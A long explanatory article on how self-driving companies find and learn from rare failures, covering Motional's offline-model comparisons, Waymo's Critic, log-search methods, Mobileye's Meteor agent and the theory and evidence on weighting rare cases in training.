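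The pipeline checks predictions against what happened. Suppose the car predicted that a pedestrian would walk four metres along the pavement, but after one metre she turned and walked three metres into the road. Her position is 4.2 metres from the predicted one, and her heading is off by 90 degrees. Motional stores both errors in a database, so an engineer can search for all the scenes in which they were large.

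Comparing the car's model with an offline model helps when a company enters a new city, because nobody has to guess what will be unusual there. When Motional expanded to Santa Monica, its cars met many more pedestrians carrying surfboards, which its data from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore did not include. If the car's model misses some of these people and the offline model finds them, they enter the dataset without anyone having written a trigger for surfboards.

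Hindsight can also catch confident mistakes, since the comparison doesn't depend on the car model's confidence. Over ten seconds of video, a bicycle on a car's rack stays the same distance from the car, but this helps the offline model only if it has learned to treat the bicycle and car as one object. Like the networks in an ensemble, the two models may share a mistake if they learned from the same labels. Motional's offline labels, which it calls "ground truth", are another model's output, and the company gives no error rate for them.

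The large model also runs in the cloud, so it can check a recording only after the car uploads it. A company with a fleet as large as Tesla's can therefore check only the clips that its triggers have selected. As with uncertain detections, many of the errors the model finds won't affect how the car should drive.

### Waymo's Critic

A driverless car may detect every object correctly and still drive badly, for example by passing a pedestrian too closely or hesitating in the middle of a junction. Without a human driver, there is no human path to compare with the car's and no one to take over. Waymo therefore uses the Critic to evaluate the driving itself. According to Waymo, the Critic examines the millions of miles that the cars travel each week, along with tens of billions in simulation. It assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable its braking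 feels.

Waymo builds the Critic in two stages. It first adapts its foundation model, a large general model of driving scenes, to analyse driving behaviour. This "teacher" is too large to process hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce its output and runs those on the logs. The foundation model also produces lists of objects and lanes, which Waymo says give the Critic verifiable signals. An ordinary program could use such lists to calculate how close the car came to a pedestrian or check whether it crossed a solid line, but deciding whether the car hesitated too long takes learned judgment. Waymo then generates better driving for the scenes that the Critic flags and trains on that.

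Waymo warns that without a good Critic, its driving model would be "grading its own homework". Yet the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. Waymo regards this as a strength, and an improvement to the foundation model can indeed benefit all three, but they can also have the same blind spots. If the foundation model can't tell deep floodwater from a wet road, the car may drive into the water, the Critic may not flag the approach, and the simulator may reproduce the flood as a puddle. The Critic also verifies Waymo's fixes, so a mistake it can't recognise could pass that check as well.

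The best check on the Critic is therefore evidence that doesn't come from the foundation model. Waymo uses feedback from riders and local communities to find problems, and expert human judgment to decide whether to release software. Rider reports could help estimate how many failures the Critic misses. If riders reported 40 episodes of poor driving and the Critic had flagged 30 of them on its own, its recall for that kind of episode would be about 75%. The estimate would not cover failures that riders rarely notice, such as cutting off a cyclist behind the car. Waymo's posts give no figures for how many failures the Critic misses or how many of its flags are false.

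### Driverless or supervised miles?

Waymo and Tesla disagree about which miles improve the software most. Waymo says that supervised miles are no substitute for driverless ones, and calls upgrading a driver-assistance system to full autonomy a "false summit".

The best argument for this view is that some failures need time to develop. Suppose a car meets a delivery van on a narrow street, and each waits for the other. A supervising driver would press the accelerator after two seconds, and the log would show a brief hesitation. Without a driver, the standoff might last five minutes while a queue forms behind the car and someone tries to squeeze past. People may also behave differently around a driverless car, since they can't make eye contact with a driver or wave one through. A company that has only supervised miles might not know these problems exist.

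Tesla's recent history gives Waymo's argument some support. In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity" (CleanTechnica, *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). By May the supervised fleet had passed that mark, with more than 3.7 billion of the miles in cities (Carscoops). Yet in October *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported that customers' cars would not drive themselves until the second quarter of 2027, and then only as part of the robotaxi service. The delay shows that a mileage total is a poor way to predict when the software will be ready, though it doesn't prove Musk wrong, because he had said only that the miles were needed.

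Tesla's argument relies on events that don't depend on who is driving. A car ahead can spin on a wet highway whether a person, a supervised system or a robotaxi is behind it, and a larger fleet will record more such accidents. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that Tesla had shipped its driving software to 1.3 million vehicles, in places as different as Dutch construction zones and Chinese mountain roads. Tesla also collects rare scenes from people driving manually. He credits this data for the software's response when a car ahead lost control. The Tesla braked at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car had hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane. This is an example of the events a large fleet can supply, but a single success doesn't establish how often the software would fail.

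A driver supervising the car may also prevent a crash by taking over, so the company can learn from the car's mistake and her correction without anyone getting hurt.

Even for failures that take time to develop, a large supervised fleet may record more complete cases than a smaller driverless one. Suppose such a failure begins once in ten million miles. Tesla's supervised fleet, at about 200 million miles a week, would encounter 20 a week, and Waymo's, at four million, would encounter 0.4. If Tesla's drivers stepped in early in 95% of cases, one failure a week would still continue uninterrupted. Waymo's fleet would record more complete failures only if Tesla's drivers interrupted more than 98% of theirs. This assumes that both systems fail equally often and that Tesla's triggers catch the uninterrupted cases. The second assumption is doubtful, because a driver who does nothing sets off no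 trigger. Drivers are also most likely to interrupt the dangerous failures, so the uninterrupted ones would mostly be mild.

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* takes neither side and calls more data "necessary, but not sufficient". Mobileye has its own interest in the question, since it was presenting its tools for finding failures and training on them.

Both companies have used both kinds of miles. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of manual driving, but says its driverless miles now far outnumber the manual ones. Tesla has started to collect driverless miles too. It had 380,000 by July 2026, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, and a million by early September, according to Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026). To test the two kinds directly, a company could train the same model on equal amounts of each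 and compare how often the two versions failed without a supervisor. Neither company appears to have published such a test.

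## How do engineers search stored logs for more cases of one failure?

A driver's override or a disagreement with an offline model gives engineers a single clip. It might show a man walking out between two parked cars in low sun. The nearer car's hood hides his legs, the network detects him a second too late, and the fleet car brakes hard. One clip is too few to train on, and it doesn't show whether the hidden legs or the low sun caused the delay. The team needs hundreds of similar clips. A new trigger would collect them from future driving, but the company's stored logs may already contain them.

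### Rules over auto-labels

Auto-labels give the type, position and speed of each object in a recording, so engineers can search them much like a database. A rule for the late braking might be:

pedestrian within 15 m, and not on a crossing, and car braking harder than 3 m/s²

The rule is easy to read and quick to run, and an engineer can always see why a clip matched. But, like a hard-braking trigger, it misses the clips in which the car never reacted to the pedestrian, which are worse failures. A better test would be whether the pedestrian's path crossed the car's path within three seconds, whatever the car did. The rule also leaves out the hidden legs, because the labels may not record which parts of a person are visible. If the offline model also missed a pedestrian, no rule that searches its labels will find that pedestrian.

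Many systems now in production still rely mainly on rules, according to *EmbedAnythingAV* (Jacobson, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Uber's AV Labs.

### How Waymo mined its public dataset

Waymo combined rules with a language model to build the dataset it published as *WOD-E2E*. The dataset has 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, in eleven categories. The *WOD-E2E* supplement lists the criteria for each category, including these:

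| Category | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|
| Construction | "Uniformed pedestrians directing traffic" |
| Cyclists | "Cyclists losing control nearby" |
| Foreign object debris | "Interactions with animals on road" |
| Single-lane maneuvers | Meeting a vehicle with an open door on a narrow road |
| Special vehicles | "Pull-over required due to the emergency vehicles" |
| Spotlight | Gemini, Google's language model, searches for particular rare objects |

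Most of the criteria rely on auto-labels for the objects in the scene, their movements, their predicted paths and the map. Waymo published the criteria only in words, so outsiders can't tell how close a cyclist must be or what counts as losing control. The Gemini search helps with objects that the auto-labels have no category for.

To test the method, Waymo ran it on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Reviewers kept 30% of those, roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. That covers all the categories together, so an average category would account for about 190 miles, or one mile in 34,000.

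The reviewers checked only what the search flagged, so the 0.03% leaves out any difficult scenes it missed. If the search found half of the difficult scenes, the true share would be 0.06%. The criteria also select scenes that look difficult, whether or not Waymo's software handled them badly. An engineer investigating the late braking could start from the pedestrian category, run the network on each segment and keep those in which it detects a pedestrian late.

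### Searching by similarity

Some similarities are hard to define with a rule, but an engineer can search for them using an example. The search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images, video clips or sentences. The network is trained to give similar content similar numbers. Tesla's tunnel-exit trigger uses much the same kind of numbers.

The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

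similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the clip of the man between the parked cars has the embedding (4, 3) and a clip of a child stepping out from behind a bus has (3, 4), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A clip of an empty highway with the embedding (−3, 4) would score (−12 + 12) / 25, or 0, against the first clip. A nearest-neighbour search returns the stored clips with the highest scores.

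Engineers can also search by typing a description. *AI for Mining Massive Autonomy Datasets* (2025), from Applied Intuition, which sells search tools to carmakers, describes a model trained on more than five billion image-text pairs from the internet. Training gives an image and its description similar embeddings, so an engineer can type "pedestrians jaywalking" and find matching images.

The company has to embed each recording only once. General Motors embeds the objects that a detector finds in each image, for less than a dollar per million embeddings, according to *Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Four cameras sampled four times a second produce 57,600 images an hour. With one embedding per image, a million hours of driving would cost less than $58,000 to embed, but would take about three years at 50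 million embeddings a day.

GM sorts its stored embeddings into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the query. This saves time and memory compared with checking every embedding, but it can miss a good match in another cluster.

Off-the-shelf embeddings work poorly for searching driving clips. Jacobson and colleagues tested whether a model could use a written description to find the right clip among 991. A general-purpose model ranked the right clip first for 13.7% of the descriptions and among the top ten for 40%. After the researchers trained the model on 5,665 driving clips with descriptions, these figures rose to 54% and 91%. A company's archive contains far more clips that could outrank the right one. But an engineer who wants hundreds of similar cases doesn't need one particular clip, and some clips that count as errors in this test would be useful to her.

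Search results also depend on what the embedding represents. Applied Intuition's tool embedded single frames, so it could recognise a man between parked cars but not tell whether he was walking out or standing still. *Multimodal Scenario Similarity Search for Autonomous Driving* (Matuszka, Tamásy and Szolár, 2026) compared searches based on images with searches based on how the surrounding road users moved. Movement worked well for cut-ins, turns and queues, and images worked better when appearance mattered. Using both gave the best results overall. Jacobson and colleagues, by contrast, gained nothing from adding the recording car's own path to the video. That path probably gives little information about a scene, since a car can drive straight ahead in almost any scene.

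Small objects are also hard to find. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test with 423,798 images and 90 rare categories, including wheelbarrows, animals, and bicycles on the backs of cars. People spent eight months inspecting every image, so the researchers know what a search misses as well as what it finds. Text queries worked better than queries using five example images, but Embacher and colleagues call even the best results unsatisfactory. In the category that includes balls and shopping carts, half the objects were smaller than about 28 by 28 pixels, and an embedding of the whole image may barely reflect something that small. GM's method of embedding each object separately should help if the detector finds the object.

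If a search keeps confusing two things, GM can use fewer than 100 labeled examples to adjust how it converts the text query into an embedding, without changing the stored embeddings. This adjustment can't add details that the stored embeddings never captured.

### Asking in ordinary language

Many useful questions are about how objects relate to each other and what caused what, such as whether the car braked for the pedestrian or for the red light behind him. Liu and colleagues write that embedding searches can't reliably answer such questions. A vision-language model, which takes images or video along with text and replies in text, has a better chance because it can process the whole clip together with the question.

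A vision-language model is too expensive to run on millions of clips, and Liu and colleagues add that it can miss subtle events in long videos unless the prompt is very specific. GM therefore uses embeddings to pick a few candidate clips and gives only those to the model, along with views from other cameras and footage from just before and after. The model can reject bad candidates but cannot recover clips that the embedding search missed.

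A language model can also write the rules. For the benchmark in *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2026) wrote 28 small functions, such as one that finds turning vehicles and another that finds objects near each other. The language model combines these functions into a short program that searches for a described scene. If the scene is a car following a vehicle while a jaywalker crosses in front of that vehicle, the program selects vehicles ahead of the car, keeps those with a pedestrian crossing in front of them, and excludes pedestrians on a crosswalk. The program runs on tracks, which record where each object was from moment to moment.

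### How accurate is language search?

*RefAV* has 10,000 descriptions and 1,000 recordings of 15 to 20 seconds. One of its measures is balanced accuracy, which shows how well a method separates recordings that match a description from recordings that don't:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of matches accepted + share of non-matches rejected)

Guessing scores 50%. A stricter measure, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100 and also requires the method to pick out the right object at the right moments.

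The organisers made the test harder for a 2026 competition. According to the project's *RefAV* code page, they increased the number of visual events from 120 to 600 and paired every description with both matching and non-matching recordings. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

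| Version | Method | Balanced accuracy | HOTA-Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Similarity of image and text embeddings | 51.1% | 17.2 |
| Original | GPT-5, given tracks and maps | 58.4% | 37.2 |
| Original | Rules written by a language model | 71.8% | 50.1 |
| Original | The same, with tracks labeled by people | 81.1% | 64.8 |
| 2026 | Rules written by a language model | 70.5% | 26.3 |
| 2026 | Competition winner | 77.1% | 38.5 |
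| 2026 | Highest balanced accuracy (second place) | 80.8% | 37.0 |

Embeddings did barely better than guessing, but the method compared the text with a cropped picture of one object at a time. A crop of a car doesn't show who is crossing in front of it, so the result is weak evidence about embeddings of whole clips. The original test also favored written rules, because a language model had produced most of its descriptions by combining the same 28 functions. The program's rules did much better with tracks labeled by people than with automatic ones, so many of the errors came from the tracks and not from misunderstanding the description.

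Language models sometimes misunderstand descriptions, though. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the third-place system, from the carmaker Xiaomi. The generated rules sometimes reversed a relationship, chose the wrong type of object or set a limit so strict that nothing matched. Small changes of wording also mattered, so the team told the model not to swap words such as "passing" and "overtaking". The system runs each rule on real recordings, then shows the language model a summary of the results and asks for corrections. The largest improvement came from better functions, which raised HOTA-Temporal on a separate set of recordings from 24.0 to 31.5. Some of these functions use a vision-language model to check things the tracks don't record, such as the state of a traffic light.

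An accuracy of 80% is much less useful than it sounds in a real archive because matches are rare, which is also why most of a trigger's uploads can be false alarms. If one clip in 100,000 is a match, a search that accepts 80% of matches and rejects 80% of other clips would return about 25,000 wrong clips for each right one. Engineers would have to narrow the archive first, or rank the results and review only the top few hundred.

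Speed is also a problem. The benchmark's 1,000 recordings total about four hours of driving. In the 2025 version of their paper, Davidson and colleagues judged their method too slow for real-world use and left its performance on larger collections to future work.

### Mobileye's Meteor

In these searches, a person decides what to look for. Mobileye has built an AI agent called Meteor that decides this itself. Mobileye's paper *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes how it works.

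Mobileye first indexes millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model writes a description of about 120 words for each clip, scores the clip for qualities such as visibility and rarity, and records the weather, time of day and road type. The index also holds embeddings of clips, frames and individual objects, so Meteor can combine text, similarity and filters in one search.

Meteor then examines the current model's failures on its training data and proposes a cause. In one example, the model had given too little weight to people whose bodies were partly out of view. Meteor hypothesized that the model needed a visible head, torso and legs, and did badly when an object, bulky clothing or the edge of the image hid some of them. This could explain the case of the man between the parked cars.

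To test the hypothesis, Meteor wrote five queries:

- "Missing body parts"
- "Partial pedestrian body"
- "Torso visible, no legs"
- "Feet hidden by car hood"
- "Draped clothing person"

Meteor runs such queries, re-sorts the results and picks the most informative images. It then runs the driving model on them and accepts the hypothesis only if the model's loss is significantly higher than average. For example, if the average loss were 0.2, a loss of 0.9 on the retrieved images would support the hypothesis, but 0.21 would not. Meteor then passes the images for accepted hypotheses on for training, and Mobileye can generate artificial ones if the archive has too few.

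The test is a good safeguard against explanations that merely sound right, but it can't establish the cause. Pedestrians with hidden legs are often farther away, in crowds or in poor light, and any of these could raise the loss. A fairer test would compare them with fully visible pedestrians at similar distances and in similar light. If the loss were just as high for both groups, hidden legs would not be the problem. The choice of the "most informative" images could also bias the result. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't define the term, and if Meteor tends to select images that are hard for the model, the loss will be high whether or not the hypothesis is right.

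### Reproducible failures and one-off oddities

Meteor's test is meant to separate reproducible failures from one-off failures. A failure is reproducible if the model keeps failing across many variations of a situation, such as different people with hidden legs on different streets. A one-off failure might come from a strange reflection in one frame or a wrong label. Mobileye also excludes "black swan" events, its term for combinations of conditions so unusual that they will practically never recur.

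The distinction matters because Mobileye's training method concentrates on the worst failures. If an annotator has labeled a statue as a pedestrian, a model that correctly ignores it will have a high loss, and extra training on that image would teach the model the annotator's mistake. Averaging over many images of the same situation reduces the effect of one bad label, but it doesn't help if the same error runs through all of them, as when a labeling system labels every shop-window mannequin as a person. Meteor could then accept a reproducible "failure" in which the driving model was right.

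Whether something counts as a one-off also depends on how broadly the agent describes it. An aeroplane on the road is very unusual, but it can also be described as a large unfamiliar object blocking the road, which is fairly common. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as one that the agent can name, which is practical because Meteor needs words to search for more examples. But a model might fail repeatedly on a pattern of light and texture that has no obvious name, and Meteor could dismiss each failure as a one-off.

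Mobileye's account is the only evidence for how well Meteor works. The company unveiled Meteor in May 2026 with selected examples, but did not say how many hypotheses it had tested, how many it had accepted, or how often an accepted one turned out to be wrong.

### What searches miss

A second kind of search can help estimate how many cases of a known failure are still unfound in the archive, just as rider reports could help estimate what Waymo's Critic misses. Say a rule finds 200 real cases and an embedding search finds 150, with 100 found by both. The embedding search found half of the rule's cases, so it may have found half of all cases, which would make 300 in total. The two searches together found 250, leaving about 50 unfound. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to miss the same hard cases, such as people who are far away or almost completely hidden.

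Log searches can't count failures that nobody has thought to look for. A rule needs a condition, a text query needs words, and even a search by example needs one clip that somebody already recognised as a failure. Meteor generates its own descriptions, but only for errors that produce a high loss against the existing labels. If the labels and the driving model both omit a low chain across a car park entrance, the loss is low and Meteor misses the error.

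Datasets built by searching have the same gap. Embacher and colleagues warn that selecting scenes by a predefined list of objects can leave out the hardest cases, and anyone who later tests a search method on such a dataset won't see that those cases are missing. Embacher's team instead had people check every image, but still only for 90 categories chosen in advance.

Some methods depend less on a description. Motional, for example, compares its cars' detections with those of an offline model. Software can also group similar clips and pick out those that fit no group, but Applied Intuition notes that these methods often rely on hand-picked features, which bring their own biases. Watching clips at random avoids those biases, but it is as impractical as checking a trigger's rejected frames, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the failure.

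## Why do rare cases need extra weight in training?

A search like Meteor's might find 500 clips of pedestrians whose legs are hidden. If engineers simply add them to a training set of 50 million clips, about one in every 100,000 examples will be one of these clips. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that the ordinary examples can then drown out what the network learns from the rare ones. This is the main theoretical argument for mining.

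### Signal and noise

In many ordinary scenes, more than one action is right. A driver can change lanes now or wait for the next gap, but the recording shows only one choice. Suppose half of drivers make each choice, and the network has correctly learned to give each a probability of 50%. Whichever choice the next example shows, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and the training step pushes the weights towards that choice. A later example of the other choice pushes them back. The pushes average out to zero, but they rarely cancel exactly, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads.

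Mobileye compares these random pushes with the push from a rare case that has only one right answer. Say the rare case makes up a share p of the examples, and training runs for T steps with one example per step. The case comes up about pT times and always pushes the same way, so its signal grows in proportion to pT. The random pushes add up like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Each of them also points in an arbitrary direction among d dimensions, where d is how many numbers describe an input. Only about 1/√d of the push falls along the direction that matters for the rare case. Leaving out constant factors:

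signal ≈ pT

noise ≈ √(T/d)

signal / noise ≈ p√(Td)

The network learns the case reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes

T ≈ 1 / (d p²)

With d = 1,000, the formula gives these figures:

| How often the case occurs | Steps needed | Times the network has met it by then |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 examples | 100,000 | 10 |
| Once in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| Once in a million | 1 billion | 1,000 |

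A case that becomes ten times rarer therefore takes 100 times as many steps. Training only ten times as long would show the network ten examples, as before, but the signal would be 10 and the noise about 32. Conversely, if engineers raise a case's share of the training set from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the steps needed fall from 10 million to 100,000.

The penalty applies only to cases rarer than about one in d. For more common cases, the formula gives a learning time too short for the network to have seen even one example, so it can't hold there.

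### From one rare case to the long tail

Mobileye models the whole long tail by assuming that cases follow a Zipf distribution. If the cases are ranked from most to least common, the probability of the case at rank i is proportional to i^−β, where β is greater than 1. With β = 2, the tenth case is 100 times rarer than the first. With β = 1.25, it is only about 18 times rarer. The tail is then heavier, meaning that more of the total probability lies far down the list.

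The network learns the common cases first. Its error ε is then roughly the combined probability of all the cases it hasn't reached:

ε ≈ i^−(β−1)

Since p ≈ i^−β, the rarest case it has learned has probability p ≈ ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting this into T ≈ 1/(d p²) and solving for the error, with d held fixed, gives

ε ≈ T^−(β−1)/(2β)

The exponent is −1/4 for β = 2 and −0.1 for β = 1.25. With an exponent of −0.1, reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

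Part of this slowness would remain even without noise. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a learner that memorises each case the first time it appears, so it makes mistakes only on cases it hasn't seen. For Zipf data, its error falls as T^(−(β−1)/β), an exponent twice Mobileye's.

| β | Exponent with Mobileye's noise | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent without noise | Data needed to halve the error |
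|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | 16 times as much | −0.5 | 4 times as much |
| 1.25 | −0.1 | 1,024 times as much | −0.2 | 32 times as much |

The uneven frequencies are enough to make the memorising learner's error follow a power law. If all cases were equally common, the error would fall exponentially, as *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) also shows.

Hutter found that noisy labels did not change the exponent for Zipf data, but his model stores each case in its own table entry, so a confusing label for one case can't affect another. The cases in Mobileye's network share weights, so the extra factor of two depends on how much common examples interfere with rare ones. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) reports that neural networks trained to classify synthetic data with Zipf frequencies eventually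 improved at the noise-free rate, but those data did not have Mobileye's ambiguous labels.

Mobileye points out that an exponent of 0.1 is close to the figures it cites for large language models. This is weak support, because the company has not measured β for driving, and choosing a suitable β can produce any exponent between 0 and 0.5.

### Where the proof could fail

Mobileye proves its result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one example at a time, and says a similar analysis holds for larger batches. In its artificial dataset, nine in ten examples belong to a single common type, and each of these is randomly given one of two equally likely labels. The rest are rare cases, each with a fixed label, and their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution.

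The noise step of the argument has a gap. In the trained network that Mobileye constructs, each hidden unit for a group of rare cases is off for common examples. A unit that is off receives no gradient, so common examples can't change its weights. The random walk can therefore happen only earlier in training, while those units still respond to common examples. Mobileye doesn't show how long that period lasts. It conjectures, without proof, that deeper networks would suffer more.

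The argument also assumes stochastic gradient descent, in which every weight uses the same learning rate. Most large models use a variant such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights that matter only for rare cases still take reasonably large steps. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues tested the difference on images of handwritten digits. They added about 10,000 artificial classes with five examples each, which together made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both halves. Each step used the whole dataset, so random sampling can't explain the failure. Gradient descent learned the rare classes slowly because each contributed little to the gradient. The experiment measured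 loss on the training images, so it doesn't show whether the network could recognise new images from the rare classes.

Mobileye's construction also allows the answers to rare cases to be random, so learning one rare case doesn't help with the next. In driving, learning can carry over to rare cases. A network that has learned to recognise a torso on ordinary pavements will more easily learn to recognise a pedestrian whose legs are behind a car.

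### Three things to minimise

Even a network that learns perfectly from its data may keep failing on a rare case if fixing that case barely lowers the training loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist in the road, facing oncoming traffic. If this scene occurs once in ten million examples and the network gets it wrong every time, with a loss of 4.6, it adds 0.00000046 to the average loss. If the average is 0.2, reducing the loss on everything else by a thousandth of one percent lowers the average about four times as much as fixing the motorcyclist case would.

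The problem also doesn't show up in the usual safety figure, the mean time between failures. A car that fails at random once in ten million scenes can have the same average as one that fails only on fallen motorcyclists, but every time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider the second car unacceptable because its failure is reproducible. Even if both cars cause the same expected number of injuries, the second puts all of the risk on motorcyclists, and its average would get worse in a city with more motorcycles. Its failure is also easier to fix, because engineers can collect examples of it.

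Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare three objectives. In each, ℓ is the loss on one example:

- **Average loss:** minimise E[ℓ], the mean over all examples.
- **Worst example:** minimise max ℓ, the highest loss on any single example.
- **Worst scenario:** minimise max over s of E[ℓ over variations of s], where s is a scenario such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic".

A hypothetical training set of 100,000 images shows how they differ. The figure on one of its pedestrian warning signs is wrongly labeled as a real person.

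| Scenario | Images | Average loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 99,890 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Fallen motorcyclist | 10 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Pedestrian warning sign | 100 | 0.12 | 6.9 |

The first objective concentrates on ordinary traffic, which accounts for 99% of the total loss. The second objective picks out the mislabeled sign, which the network classified correctly. The third objective picks out the motorcyclists, because the 99 correctly labeled signs outweigh the mislabeled one.

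The second objective is the one behind boosting, a classic method that trains a model, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. One wrong label can disrupt this process because a good model's answer never matches the wrong label, so the example's weight keeps growing. If each round doubles the weight of the failures, a single mislabeled example among a million that the model otherwise handles correctly will hold about half of the total weight after 20 rounds.

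Ignoring every odd example would also be a mistake. Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner that has seen something only once can't tell whether it is an outlier or the first example of a moderately rare kind. In a Zipf-like dataset with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7% in accuracy. A driving company can find out whether an odd image is an outlier by looking for more images of the same situation, but not by changing the weight of the single image.

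Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe their third objective, scenario boosting, as a game in which Meteor looks for the scenario with the highest average loss and the driving network trains to reduce that loss. Their own point about ambiguity implies a weakness in this objective. Even a perfect network has an average loss of 0.69 in the lane-change scene, so once every fixable scenario falls below that, Meteor would keep selecting lane changes although the network has nothing left to learn from them. Engineers would have to subtract the unavoidable part of the loss, which is hard to estimate for a rare scene. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give no experiment comparing the three objectives.

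### The case for scale

A rival view is that larger models, broader pretraining and more data will improve rare cases along with everything else. Waymo has published some of the best evidence for this. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving. As computing power increased, the loss fell towards a constant, following a power law. The models also failed less often in closed-loop tests, where the surroundings can react to the car. These tests used scenes chosen to be interesting and varied, and a model failed if the car collided or made much more or less progress than the human driver had.

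Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concluded that developers can begin to "know with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will improve performance. Baniodeh and colleagues were more cautious, writing that their experiments covered too small a range to establish a power law for the closed-loop results. They did not report results for rare scenes separately, but they noted that driving straight dominates the data and asked whether sampling harder scenes would let a model learn more from less data.

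*STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also from Waymo, reports a similar benefit for object detection. The researchers trained detectors on 50 million examples and then fine-tuned them on Waymo's public dataset. Enlarging the model from 96 million to 483 million parameters raised its overall detection score from 71.5 to 78.3. The score for pedestrians rose the most, from 66.8 to 75.1, and in one scene the larger model detected a pedestrian at a crosswalk whom the smaller one missed. But the scores cover only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so they don't show how much a larger model helps with rare objects. More data also helped, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute partly to repetition in driving data and partly to the quality of the auto-labels.

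*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) found that a larger model gained most on lane changes, the least common manoeuvre, which made up 3% of the data. A network with 31.5 million parameters predicted lane changes as well after 1,815 hours of data as one with 18.4 million did after 8,192 hours, which is 78% less data. For keeping in lane, it needed 64% less. However, a manoeuvre that makes up 3% of the data is hardly rare. The smaller network would also have needed an estimated 273,000 more hours to reduce its overall error by another 5%. In closed-loop tests, the distance between failures stopped improving after 256 hours of training data.

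The evidence for broad pretraining is mixed. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) tested six models on unusual scenes without training them on the dataset. Alpamayo 1.5, the best of the models that reason in language before driving, averaged 4.69 on the manoeuvre score, against 3.52 for the best conventional end-to-end model. But another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, below both conventional models. The models also differed in their driving data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

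Adding more data of the same kind can soon stop helping much. When NVIDIA trained a small version of its *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) model on datasets of different sizes, increasing the data from 100,000 to 500,000 clips reduced the average error by 13.4%. Increasing it to two million brought the total reduction to only 14.0%. Every version trained for the same number of steps, so the largest dataset might have helped more with longer training.

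The two views overlap. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count pretraining among the methods that improve the signal, and Waymo combines large models with mining and simulation. They disagree about where to put additional effort.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, kept the training set at two million demonstrations but doubled the number from two scenario types that the model handled badly, which meant adding only hundreds or thousands. Errors on those types fell by 9.7% to 16.9%, and by 22.8% to 32.9% when the researchers quadrupled the number. Across all scenarios, average error scaled with the amount of data to the power −0.188, so doubling the whole dataset would cut it by about 12%. The small targeted addition therefore reduced error on those two types by roughly as much as millions of extra demonstrations would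 reduce the average. However, the errors came from open-loop tests, and the experiment didn't vary model size.

An experiment could separate the two views by varying both model size and the rarity of a scenario. A company could train small and large models on datasets of equal size, with the scenario making up one example in 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000, and then count failures on new examples in closed-loop tests. If a model needs about the same number of examples of the scenario however rare it is, there is no noise penalty. If it needs ten times as many when the scenario is ten times rarer, Mobileye's formula is right. If the benefit of extra weight shrinks as the model grows, a company with enough computing power may not need much mining.

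### What oversampling does to probabilities

The simplest way to give rare cases more weight is to show them to the network more often than they occur, which engineers call oversampling. *M4World* (2026) describes a model that generates driving video and often has fewer than five clips of a given rare object to learn from. Its developers fine-tune it on an equal mix of rare and ordinary clips, using the ordinary ones to keep it from drifting away from normal driving.

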